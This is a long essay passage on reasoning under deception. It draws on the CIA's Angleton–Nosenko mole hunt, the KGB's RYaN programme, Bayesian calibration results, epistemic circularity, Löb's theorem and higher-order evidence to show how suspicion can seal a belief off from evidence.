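Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written about how groups form beliefs, also starts from widespread deception but gives more constructive advice. She argues against simply deferring to a canonical view, such as a court's verdict or a scientific consensus, because such views can't keep up with everything individuals know, and both lies and self-deception distort them. For example, someone who has seen Bob steal her wallet should guard her belongings around him even if she can't convince anyone else.

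Taylor wants people to build their own models of the world and to share their evidence and reasoning as well as their conclusions, so that others can check them. Like Habryka, she wants people to rely less on official sources. But she also wants them to fact-check one another and keep building a shared body of knowledge, which they can't do if they just stop listening. Habryka ranks learning to think from first principles as roughly the best response to an adversarial environment, though his model doesn't include it.

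Her advice suits some people better than others. One reader replied that a shoemaker can rely mostly on received wisdom, but a scientist can't. Another answered that even a shoemaker needs reasonably honest sources, which Jews in eastern Europe in the late 1930s did not have. First-hand observation isn't always safe from deception either. In 1940, the British detected German decoy beams with their own receivers.

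Most knowledge comes through other people. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) study public claims that rest on chains of testimony, inference, certification and unspoken trust. People who make a claim normally commit themselves to backing it up, which entitles others to repeat it without checking everything again. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that deceivers exploit these commitments and entitlements, and that the usual accounts of echo chambers and spreading misinformation don't explain how.

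Suppose three newspapers report that a medicine works, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 9. If they investigated independently, the combined ratio is 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, which raises a 50 per cent belief to 99.9 per cent. If all three relied on the same survey, the combined ratio may be only 9, and the belief should rise only to 90 per cent. If the manufacturer rigged the survey to favour the medicine whether or not it works, the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 50 per cent. The manufacturer can do this without corrupting any of the newspapers.

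A reader who distrusts one of the newspapers and switches to another is no better off, because both depend on the survey. Moldoveanu and Baum propose ways to audit such chains and repair breaches of trust, using maps of what each person knows and what each knows about the others' knowledge. Their proposal, though only an outline, addresses a weakness that Habryka's strategies largely miss. An audit also needs access to the original evidence, which a deceiver can make hard to find by leaving the source of a claim vague.

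## How suspicion protects a framework from evidence

A reader can check a chain of testimony only if she trusts at least one link in it, so someone who thinks an adversary controls every link can't check any of them. A *self-sealing framework* explains contrary evidence in advance, so the evidence can't count against it. For example, a man who believes that his neighbours are plotting against him, and that plotters always act friendly, will learn nothing from a neighbour's friendliness. Some of the CIA's most experienced officers reasoned in much this way during the 1960s.

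### Angleton, Golitsyn and Nosenko

From 1954 to 1974, James Angleton ran CIA counterintelligence, the work of catching and misleading enemy spies. He believed that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had placed moles high in the CIA and was sending false defectors to protect them.

The idea had some basis. Royden's *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011) recounts that Angleton had served in wartime London, where the British identified virtually all the German agents in England and used many of them to deceive Germany. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police had controlled a supposed opposition group, the Trust, which several Western intelligence services secretly supported. Then in 1963 Kim Philby, a former British intelligence officer who had been close to Angleton, fled to Moscow. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (2009), the CIA historian David Robarge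 says he thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the KGB had penetrated the CIA too.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, turned this presumption into a theory. At first he knew of only one Soviet agent in the CIA, codenamed Sasha, but by 1964 he was naming five and saying there could be 30. According to *The Monster Plot*, a 1976 CIA review led by the retired officer John Hart, Golitsyn supplied a detailed framework for a hypothesis that Angleton was already inclined to accept. The agency had a diagnosis of "paranoid personality" for Golitsyn by early 1962, but his handlers treated it as a difficulty in managing the interviews, not as a reason to doubt his theories.

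Golitsyn also predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in January 1964. He said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had nothing to do with the murder.

One of Nosenko's first reports concerned Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had spied for the CIA until his arrest in 1959. Angleton and Golitsyn thought a mole had betrayed Popov, but Nosenko said the KGB had caught him by tracing letters that an American embassy officer had posted in Moscow. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer (1987), in *Nosenko*, explains that people who already believed in a mole took this innocent explanation as clear evidence that the KGB was hiding one. If Nosenko had said that a mole betrayed Popov, they would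 presumably have taken that as evidence of a mole as well.

Almost anything Nosenko did could count against him. He had lied about his rank, and when he admitted to lies, his interrogators treated the admissions as further proof that the KGB had sent him. An early translation had called a man who repaired code machines a mechanic, and when Nosenko corrected the mistake, they criticised him for changing his story. Accurate information didn't help him either, because they thought the KGB was sacrificing it to support a deception, and the more he gave away, the bigger they thought the deception was.

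Royden writes that, by the theory's logic, any Soviet intelligence officer who supported Nosenko's story was another plant, so no other officer could vouch for him. Nosenko suggested that the CIA recruit two old friends, Soviet diplomats in New York and Paris. The agency had independent reasons to think both might be open to an approach. But in July 1964 its Soviet division wrote that having heard of one of them from other sources supported its suspicion that the KGB was offering him. The CIA review concludes that the theory destroyed the basis for confirming information, because by definition no source was independent any longer.

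Thomas Powers notes in *The Monster Plot*, in the London Review of Books, that Angleton's staff had no document or defector that laid out what the KGB was trying to do. They inferred the KGB's plan from the cases, then used that plan to judge the cases. Officers called their technique "mirror reading", though Powers could not find a definition of the term in the thousands of pages they left behind.

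### What the theory cost and how the CIA abandoned it

The CIA confined Nosenko in April 1964 and kept him in custody for more than three years, over two of them in almost total isolation. Golitsyn's accusations also ended careers. Peter Karlow resigned under pressure, although the FBI had concluded that he was not Sasha. Richard Kovich's career stalled, although nobody ever found evidence against him. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family. David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, also fell under suspicion, even though he had come to believe in the plot.

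Veterans said that operations against the Soviet Union were paralyzed. Robarge is more cautious, and says that several popular claims about Angleton are not completely true or can't be proved, including that he effectively shut these operations down for years and that he ordered Nosenko's imprisonment. Nor can anyone count the Soviet officials who might have helped the CIA if it had been more welcoming.

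In December 1965 Leonard McCoy made the first protest inside the Soviet division, in a paper stressing how valuable Nosenko's information had been. Murphy rejected it. In August 1966 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, gave the division 60 days to conclude its case. The following February the division produced an 835-page report describing hundreds of gaps and discrepancies. The officer the agency asked to review the report thought it read like a prosecutor's brief.

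Helms then moved the case to the Office of Security. One of its officers, Bruce Solie, spent nine months questioning Nosenko in a friendly way, giving him a chance to tell a single coherent story. In October 1968, Solie concluded that Nosenko was genuine. Under new leadership, the Soviet division had three officers with different views re-examine the evidence. If any of them called an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. They narrowed the hundreds of discrepancies to 14. Two of them decided that Nosenko was genuine, and the third, who had been a leading advocate of the plot theory, became much less confident.

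Heuer found that many of the anomalies fitted a genuine defector as well as a false one. Nosenko had given three different dates for joining the KGB, for example, but a KGB plant would surely have memorised that date. Evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of it should change the odds of guilt. But if an analyst gives each of a hundred such pieces a ratio of 1.1 and treats them as independent, together they multiply the odds by nearly 14,000. This may help explain how a very long report could persuade people when no single page of it would have.

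Angleton never accepted the verdict. In January 1969 he was still arguing that clearing Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn, "a proven reliable KGB source". Tennent Bagley, who had submitted the long report, was still making the case against Nosenko in a 2007 book. Hart's review found no substantial support for the old suspicions, but Heuer says that it mostly attacked the methods of Bagley and the others and did not really answer their arguments. A 1981 review answered them point by point.

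The reversal may also have done harm. According to an introduction to Heuer's study, Nosenko's exoneration helped to discredit Angleton permanently and eventually contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who really was spying for the Soviet Union.

### What a denial can prove

Suppose an interrogator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a prisoner belongs to a plot. Plotters deny involvement 90 per cent of the time. Innocent prisoners deny it 95 per cent of the time, because a few of them confess to end the questioning. Out of 100 plotters and 100 innocent prisoners, 185 will deny involvement, and 90 of those are plotters. A denial should therefore lower the interrogator's estimate from 50 to 49 per cent. Of the 15 who confess, 10 are plotters, so a confession should raise the estimate to 67 per cent.

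An interrogator who gives little weight to a denial is therefore reasoning correctly. A denial is likely whether or not there is a plot, so it is weak evidence, much like a report from a spy who is probably compromised. But it is still evidence. If ten people who would all know about a plot denied it independently, at these rates, belief in the plot should fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

Another interrogator, also at 50 per cent, says that a denial would raise his estimate to 55 per cent, because plotters learn to deny everything, and that a confession would raise it to 90. These numbers can't all be right. By the rates above, he should expect a denial 92.5 per cent of the time and a confession 7.5 per cent of the time, so his average estimate after the interview would be 0.925 × 55 + 0.075 × 90, or about 58 per cent. If he knows that either answer will make him more suspicious, he should be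 more suspicious before the interview, and he has no reason to hold it.

The principle he violates is the *conservation of expected evidence*, which requires present belief to equal the average of possible future beliefs, each weighted by its probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The first product is the probability that H is true and E occurs, and the second is the probability that H is true and E does not occur. Together they cover every way H can be true. For the first interrogator they are 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to the 0.5 he started with. If one answer raises a belief, the other must lower it. When he is nearly certain of a denial, hearing one can change his belief only a little, but a confession can change it a lot.

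The officers who doubted Nosenko could reasonably give little weight to his story about Popov, because a plant would deny that there was a mole, and so would a genuine officer who had never heard of one. But the denial could count as evidence *for* a mole only if some other report would have made a mole less likely. Heuer's account suggests that hardly any report could have done so, because the officers automatically suspected any source on Soviet intelligence who failed to reveal the deception.

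It is often hard to tell from the outside whether someone is discounting weak evidence or counting everything as confirmation. A fairly good test is to ask them, before the evidence arrives, what result would lower their confidence and by roughly how much. Once they have seen the result, they can too easily think of a reason they expected it.

### Whether the believer is irrational

In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that people can keep a belief despite contrary evidence for purely rational reasons. They test a belief using *auxiliary hypotheses*, assumptions that connect it to what they observe. When a prediction fails, they can attribute some of the failure to these assumptions, which form a "protective belt" around the main belief.

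Suppose Angleton was 90 per cent sure that the CIA had a mole, and 60 per cent sure that Nosenko was an honest officer who would have heard about one. Nosenko then says there is no mole. If Nosenko was certain to say this unless both beliefs were true, Angleton's confidence in a mole should fall from 90 to 78 per cent, and his confidence in Nosenko from 60 to 13 per cent. Angleton loses much more confidence in Nosenko than in the mole, although no step in the calculation is biased.

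Angleton should still become less confident that there is a mole, however. After two more defectors like Nosenko, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of being honest and well informed, his confidence should be down to 37 per cent. He could avoid this by assuming that one KGB plan controlled all of them, so that if one was false the others were too. A dozen defectors would then provide little more evidence than one. The assumption is coherent, but the argument depends mostly on it, so it needs evidence of its own.

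The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doesn't think people revise their beliefs in anything like this way, and describes the process as a "psychological immune system". An experiment C. Daniel Batson published in 1975 is hard to explain on the more charitable view. He gave religious teenagers an invented news report that newly found scrolls showed the resurrection was a hoax. Those who believed in the divinity of Jesus and accepted the report as true had stronger faith afterward than before. Distrust of the newspaper can't explain this, because they believed the report.

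People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either being biased. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows how. Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a minister took a bribe, and an inquiry then clears him. They agree that inquiries clear 80 per cent of innocent ministers and 20 per cent of guilty ones, except under governments where guilty ministers rig the inquiry and are always cleared. Ann thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that theirs is such a government, and Bob thinks the chance is 90 per cent.

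The clean verdict lowers Ann's estimate of the probability of guilt to 26 per cent but raises Bob's to 53 per cent, because he thinks guilty ministers are even more likely than innocent ones to get a clean verdict. To be coherent, Bob must also accept that a verdict against the minister would have lowered his estimate to 29 per cent, since a guilty minister would probably have prevented it. Few people who dismiss an acquittal as rigged would treat a conviction as a sign of innocence.

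Bob's view of the government may come from people he trusts. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of group that often go by the same name. Members of an *epistemic bubble* don't hear outside views, perhaps only because their friends all read the same newspaper. Members of an *echo chamber* may hear outside views often, but they have learned to distrust the people who hold them. Showing someone a missing argument may burst a bubble, but showing it to members of an echo chamber can strengthen their distrust, because they expect hostile outsiders to make such arguments.

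Nguyen thinks people can be in an echo chamber without being lazy or stupid. A child who grows up in one may reason carefully from the testimony of adults she has good reason to trust. If so, better reasoning alone won't get her out, and more facts may not either. Nguyen thinks she may need to suspend her beliefs about whom to trust and start again, and that an outsider who earns her trust can help. One of his examples is Derek Black, who grew up as a prominent white nationalist and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting him to Shabbat dinners.

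Another philosopher, Endre Begby, uses the term *evidential preemption* for making a claim while warning that outsiders will deny it. Suppose a listener normally expects newspapers to deny 90 per cent of false stories about the government and 30 per cent of true ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and should make her doubt the story. If a radio host persuades her that newspapers deny 90 per cent of the true stories as well, the ratio rises to 1 and their denial is no longer evidence against the story. Begby argues that she may be responding rationally to what the host has told her, even when the host is manipulating her.

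The host may also seem more trustworthy once the denial he predicted appears, but he deserves no credit for it if the newspapers would have denied a false story just as readily. Golitsyn benefited from a similar mistake when Nosenko's appearance seemed to fulfill his prediction. Yet Nosenko never said anything against Golitsyn, and in three of the most important cases on which both men reported, Nosenko's information was better and helped to stop the KGB's operations.

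These accounts disagree about where the fault lies. On Gershman's or Jern's account, the believer may have made no error, while for Nguyen and Begby the problem often starts with whoever taught her to distrust outsiders. Mandelbaum thinks the process of revising beliefs is itself defensive. Each could be right about different people. But even under the models of rational belief, someone who takes every possible result as confirmation has broken the rules of probability, whatever her starting assumptions.

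### The KGB's search for signs of war

Angleton's colleagues collected ordinary evidence and misread it. An organisation can also go wrong earlier, by telling its staff to collect only one kind of evidence. In May 1981 KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and ordered a worldwide search for signs of these preparations. The programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

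Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later described officers' instructions to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, and blood drives. Moscow also asked them to report any rise in the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are not paid. By Gordievsky's account, his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. But they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow became more worried and asked for more.

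A long list of warning signs will produce alarms even in peacetime. One later catalogue contained 292 signs. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, officers would still find about three a week. To judge whether these meant anything, Moscow needed to know how often the same signs appeared when nobody was planning a war, but it could not learn this from officers who reported only what looked threatening.

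In November 1983 NATO commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet forces placed some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board criticised American analysts who had decided in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really fear an attack and that much of their talk of war was propaganda.

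The historian Simon Miles doubts that there was a real scare. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses Warsaw Pact records to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise, and that RYaN was still being built in 1983 and hardly worked as a warning system. If he is right, reports of lit windows were unlikely to have brought anyone close to war that November, although Gordievsky may still have accurately described how his office wrote them.

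Public statements can't show whether Soviet leaders feared war, because they would have talked about the danger whether they were frightened or making propaganda. Miles relies on what officials wrote to one another, which is better evidence. But historians still can't see many of the most secret Soviet files, where a record of real fear among the leaders would most likely be.

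## What a reasoner can prove about its own reliability

Outsiders could see that Angleton's staff were reasoning in a circle. But anyone who examines their own judgement has to use some of that judgement to do it. Philosophers, statisticians and logicians have tried to work out how much this matters.

### The gauge that checks itself

A woman who wonders whether her memory is reliable might count the times it has been right, but she would have to use her memory to recall them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, an argument is *epistemically circular* if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source.

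The philosopher William Alston argued that we cannot show that a basic source of belief, such as perception, memory or reasoning, is reliable without relying on that source. To show that a source is reliable, someone needs evidence that its results are mostly true. A man can check his eyesight against an optician's report, but he has to read the report or hear it read. If he doubts perception as a whole, he has no independent way to check it.

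Alston rejected the apparent implication that nobody is justified in trusting these sources. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he describes his results as mixed but mostly optimistic. The premises of the argument for perception are particular beliefs, such as that a cup looked blue and was blue, and don't include the claim that perception is reliable. If people can be justified in holding those beliefs without first proving that perception is reliable, they can use them to support the conclusion that it is.

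A reasoner that relies on its own judgment to prove that judgment reliable is arguing in a circle, like a fortune-teller who defends her crystal ball by asking it whether its earlier answers were right. Lynch and Silva explain in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* that Alston was uneasy about circular arguments even though he thought they could justify their conclusions, and they think he was right to be.

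In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with an example. As Barnett describes it, a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no reason to believe that it is reliable, and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is always right. This is *bootstrapping*, in which a source builds up a perfect record because its results are checked only against themselves.

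Vogel used the example against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief can count as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. On that view, Roxanne seems to know each time that the tank is full, so she should be able to come to know that the gauge works without ever testing it. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup (2012) finds recent attempts to accept this result unconvincing. Barnett thinks the error comes earlier. He argues that nobody may rely on a questionable source about anything, so Roxanne shouldn't have believed the gauge about the fuel.

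The likelihood ratio shows why her record is worthless. Suppose she thinks the gauge is equally likely to be working or stuck at "full". Either kind of gauge would pass her test every time, so the ratio is 1, and after a thousand tests she should still think there is a 50 per cent chance that the gauge works. A test that relies on the thing it tests can still be a good one, provided the thing can fail it. If she drives 600 miles without refuelling and the gauge still reads "full", she learns from the gauge itself that it is broken.

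### Rebuilding the boat at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever putting it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but not all of them at once, because they need some to stand on while they work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*. People can correct for an optical illusion, unlike a mouse, which can see but doesn't know that it has a visual system. Yudkowsky once asked in a chatroom whether there would be a nuclear war within 20 years. One man said there would be none for 100 years, and when Yudkowsky asked why he had chosen such a long period, he answered, "Pure hope." Someone who notices that a belief came from hope can see that hope is no guide to whether wars happen, and can correct for it.

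A commenter replied that a reasoner may be able to examine only parts of itself, and then find only some of its flaws. This matters more if the faults occur together. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions about her past from memory and then from a diary, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the diary will contradict nine out of ten of her false memories. If memory and diary are always wrong on the same questions, they will never disagree, and she will think both are more reliable than she would if she had caught some mistakes.

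A reasoner can correct some of her own accidental errors because they are often independent. If she misremembers an event, her diary may still record it correctly. But someone who wants her to believe something false about her past has a reason to alter the diary as well as her memory.

### Questions about a whole framework

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two kinds of question about a framework. People can answer an *internal question* by using the framework's rules, as when they use arithmetic to check whether there is a prime number between 90 and 100. An *external question*, such as whether numbers really exist, is about the framework as a whole. Carnap thought external questions have no factual answer, because evidence counts as evidence only under the rules of some framework. In his view, people can only decide whether to adopt the framework, much as a country decides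 whether to adopt the metric system.

Carnap's view doesn't excuse Angleton. Carnap allowed that evidence can show how useful a framework is, and he expected people to take this into account. His examples of frameworks were broad languages for talking about numbers or physical objects, whereas whether the KGB had sent Nosenko was an ordinary question of fact. Angleton's critics meant the same things by "defector" and "lie" as he did. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between choosing a language and accepting a theory. If he was right, evidence bears on even the broadest framework, though less directly than on a claim about one defector.

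A harder problem, which Thomas Kuhn raised in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is that the standards for judging theories can change along with the theories. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained burning better but did not explain why metals are alike. A defender of phlogiston could count this as a serious loss, while a follower of Lavoisier could say that chemistry didn't need to explain it, and each would be using a standard that favoured his own theory.

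Kuhn thought that scientists keep some shared standards even when paradigms change. In a later essay, he listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists may disagree about which matters most, but a theory whose predictions keep failing does badly on any reasonable weighting.

Donald Davidson went further in 1974 and argued that a completely closed framework makes no sense. Suppose an interpreter is learning a stranger's language. If the stranger uses a certain word whenever it rains, the interpreter guesses that it means "rain." That guess works only if the stranger usually knows when it is raining. If she were wrong about everything, the interpreter could not work out what any of her words meant, and he would have no grounds for saying that she had any beliefs. So people who disagree must already agree about a great deal.

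Davidson's argument is a good reply to anyone who says that outsiders can't understand their framework, but it doesn't show that common ground will settle a particular dispute. Angleton and his critics agreed about most of what Nosenko had said and still couldn't agree about what it meant.

### The forecaster who cannot doubt himself

A weather forecaster is *coherent* if his probabilities obey the laws of probability, and they can do so even if he knows nothing about the weather. Nobody can offer a coherent forecaster a set of bets, each fair by his own probabilities, on which he is certain to lose.

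Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that such a forecaster must be certain of his own long-run calibration. Suppose that each evening he states the probability of rain for the next day, and then sees what happens. A critic picks out a set of days to test him on, by any rule that uses only information the forecaster has the evening before. Among the days the critic has picked by day k, let pₖ be the share on which it rained, and πₖ the average forecast. If the critic goes on picking days for ever, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that

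pₖ − πₖ → 0.

The reason is that, by his own probabilities, each day's forecast is right on average whatever happened before. His errors therefore don't tend to build up in one direction, and they cancel out in the long run. If he forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, he expects about 70 wet days, give or take 5. On 10,000 such days he expects 7,000, give or take 46.

This holds however badly he has done so far. Dawid imagines a forecaster who each day names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. If the maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days, he has to regard this as a coincidence that had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. He may name a higher temperature on day 101, but he must still be certain that the maximum will exceed his figures half the time in the long run.

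A forecaster can easily be coherent and wrong. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, mentions someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. A less extreme forecaster might think that every day has a 70 per cent chance of rain, regardless of what happens on other days. If it rains on only 400 of the first 1,000 days, he will still forecast 70 per cent on day 1,001. He will also remain certain that 70 per cent of days will be wet in the long run, because the first 1,000 days don't affect an average over infinitely many days.

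A forecaster who learns can go wrong too. In one of Dawid's examples, he starts by treating every long-run rate of rain as equally likely. After r wet days out of n, his forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so after 400 wet days in 1,000 he would forecast about 40 per cent. Suppose it rains every other day. His forecasts settle at 50 per cent and half the days are wet, so he looks well calibrated. But it never rains on the day after a wet day, so a critic who tests him only on those days will find his forecasts badly wrong. He had assumed from the start that one day's weather is evidence about the next only because it is evidence about the long-run rate, so he was certain he would pass such a test.

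Dawid thinks a badly calibrated forecaster should correct himself, even though doing so is incoherent. If it has rained on only 20 per cent of the days for which he forecast 30 per cent, he could say 20 per cent next time he is inclined to say 30. But he already knew his record when he arrived at 30, so he would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid thinks people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a computer program, and replace them when they clash with experience. He admits that nothing guarantees the replacement will do better.

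Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. In his example, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 50 per cent or less, the true chance is 50 points higher. When the forecast is above 50 per cent, the true chance is 100 per cent minus the forecast. Days with a forecast of 30 per cent are then wet 80 per cent of the time. If the forecaster notices and says 80 per cent instead, they are wet 20 per cent of the time.

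Unlike the weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, a dishonest dealer responds to what buyers believe. Randomness helps against such an opponent, as it helps a convoy commander who rolls a die to choose his road. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who picks his forecasts partly at random can stay very nearly calibrated in the long run if his opponent must act before seeing each forecast. But the method requires no knowledge of the weather, so a good calibration record is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

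### Certain of success, and usually wrong

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes a related complaint about Bayesian learners, who start with probabilities and update them on new evidence by the laws of probability. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) For a wide class of questions, such a learner must be certain that it will eventually reach the truth, even when a great many possible streams of data would prevent it.

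Suppose a machine prints the results of coin tosses. Either it tosses a fair coin for ever, or it has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down before each toss and prints only tails once it has broken. A learner gives each possibility 50 per cent, and wants to know whether the results will eventually be all tails. If ten tosses look random and the last is heads, the probability she gives to this falls to 26 per cent. Five tails in a row raise it to 69 per cent, and a heads after that lowers it to 16 per cent. A long enough run of tails will always raise it above half again, until another heads brings it back down.

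The reasoner is certain that she will eventually settle on the right answer. But someone who secretly controlled the machine could keep her changing her mind forever by printing longer and longer runs of tails, each followed by a single heads.

Belot shows that, in one mathematical sense, nearly all sequences are like this. Imagine that two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add as many results as they like. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or topologically small, if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. Whatever the first player adds, the second can add a long enough run of tails, followed by a heads, to change the learner's mind twice. The set of sequences on which she succeeds is therefore meagre, although she gives it a probability of 1. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot also proves that every forecasting method fails to be calibrated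 on nearly all sequences in this sense.

Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that their method will succeed. A modest person might adopt a method and still think it could fail, but on these questions a Bayesian has to give failure a probability of zero. Belot says this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". He doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, since any method that keeps an open mind on such questions will fail on most sequences too.

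Several replies question whether the topological sense of "most" matters. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues point out that the sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half are also meagre, so anyone who expects this of a fair coin would count as immodest. The paper proposes judging modesty instead by whether people with rival opinions let shared evidence resolve their disputes. Simon Huttegger, quoted at length in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, argues that topology is about closeness and limits while probability is about rational belief, so there is no reason to expect one to constrain the other.

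Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, blames Bayesians' certainty that they will reach the truth on an extra assumption called countable additivity. Under this rule, when infinitely many possibilities exclude one another and can be listed one by one, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who drop the rule can doubt that they will reach the truth. But Gong et al., in *Deceptive Credences* (2020), show that the modest probabilities Elga proposes can lead a learner to become ever more certain of something false.

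The result also depends on the kind of question being asked. Zaffora Blando shows that when a finite amount of data can settle a question, a learner who hasn't ruled out any finite set of observations will reach the truth on every sequence of data. Whether a given group of patients all recovered is a question of this kind. The problem arises with questions about what happens forever, which few people need to answer.

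The critics seem right that Belot's result gives a learner little reason to worry when she is predicting an ordinary coin. In the two-player game, though, her opponent knows how she thinks. Topological size measures how easily such an opponent can defeat her, not how often she will fail by chance. It is therefore a fairly good guide to her risk when she buys from a dealer who has studied her, but a poor one when she forecasts the weather.

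### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Systems that include enough arithmetic can prove things about their own proofs, because logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers. If □S means "the system can prove S", then □S → S means "if the system can prove S, then S is true". This statement expresses trust in the system's proof of S.

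In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs can prove □S → S ("if this system proves S, then S is true") only if it can already prove S. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would accept that if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove the conjecture, it is true. But those axioms can't prove this conditional claim unless they can prove the conjecture itself.

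The proof uses a sentence L constructed so that the system can prove L equivalent to □L → S. Suppose the system can also prove □S → S.

1. If the system can prove L, it can prove □L → S, which is equivalent to L. It can also prove □L, because it can check its own proof of L. From these two it can prove S. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it can prove □L → □S.
2. Combining this with □S → S, it can prove □L → S.
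3. That is equivalent to L, so it can prove L.
4. Since it can prove L, it can prove □L, and with step 2 this gives S.

If S is the false statement 0 = 1, then □S → S amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this could also prove that 0 = 1. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent one can, because it can prove anything, so any such system that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent.

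These theorems concern proof from fixed axioms, and people don't form beliefs by deriving them from a fixed list. So the theorems don't show that the mind can't understand itself, though people sometimes read them that way. They also leave room for learning about one's own reliability from ordinary evidence. A mathematician who finds mistakes in 2 of her last 200 proofs can be about 99 per cent confident in the next one, even though she hasn't proved that her proofs are sound. Nor do the theorems imply that a system's proofs are wrong, since a system of arithmetic can be sound and still unable to prove that it is.

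### When a warning meets a sound argument

Suppose a doctor near the end of a long night shift calculates that a patient needs 40 milligrams of a drug. A colleague tells her, truthfully, that doctors this tired get 70 per cent of such calculations wrong. Her calculation is in fact correct. The patient's weight and the dosing formula are ordinary evidence about the dose. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether her reasoning is reliable. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) sets out three views of what she should believe.

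On the first view, the warning defeats her justification, so she should stop believing that the dose is 40 milligrams. Otherwise she could reason that the dose is 40, that she got 40, and that the warning must therefore be wrong this time. She could dismiss every such warning in the same way, much as Roxanne certifies her gauge. Calibration also supports this view, since doctors who stayed 95 per cent sure after such warnings would be right only 30 per cent of the time.

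The philosopher Michael Titelbaum defends the *right-reason* view. He agrees that it is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that it is unjustified. But he thinks any mistake about what rationality requires is itself irrational. The patient's weight and the formula support 40 milligrams, so the doctor should keep her answer and reject the conclusion that it is unjustified. The 30 per cent figure describes tired doctors in general, and a doctor who has done the calculation correctly has better evidence than that.

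But a doctor who has made a mistake feels exactly the same as one who hasn't. If both follow Titelbaum's view as best they can, both will keep their answers. A defender can reply that the view is only about which belief is rational, so it need not include a method that a tired person can follow. That is fair, but it doesn't help the doctor much.

According to *level-splitting* views, the doctor's calculation can justify her belief about the dose while the warning justifies her in believing that this belief is unjustified. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends a view of this kind, still thinks a doctor who ignores the warning can be criticized for showing a bad disposition. In 100 such cases, doctors who always keep their answers will be right 30 times and wrong 70 times. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, their total is −40, while doctors who always give up their answers score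 0.

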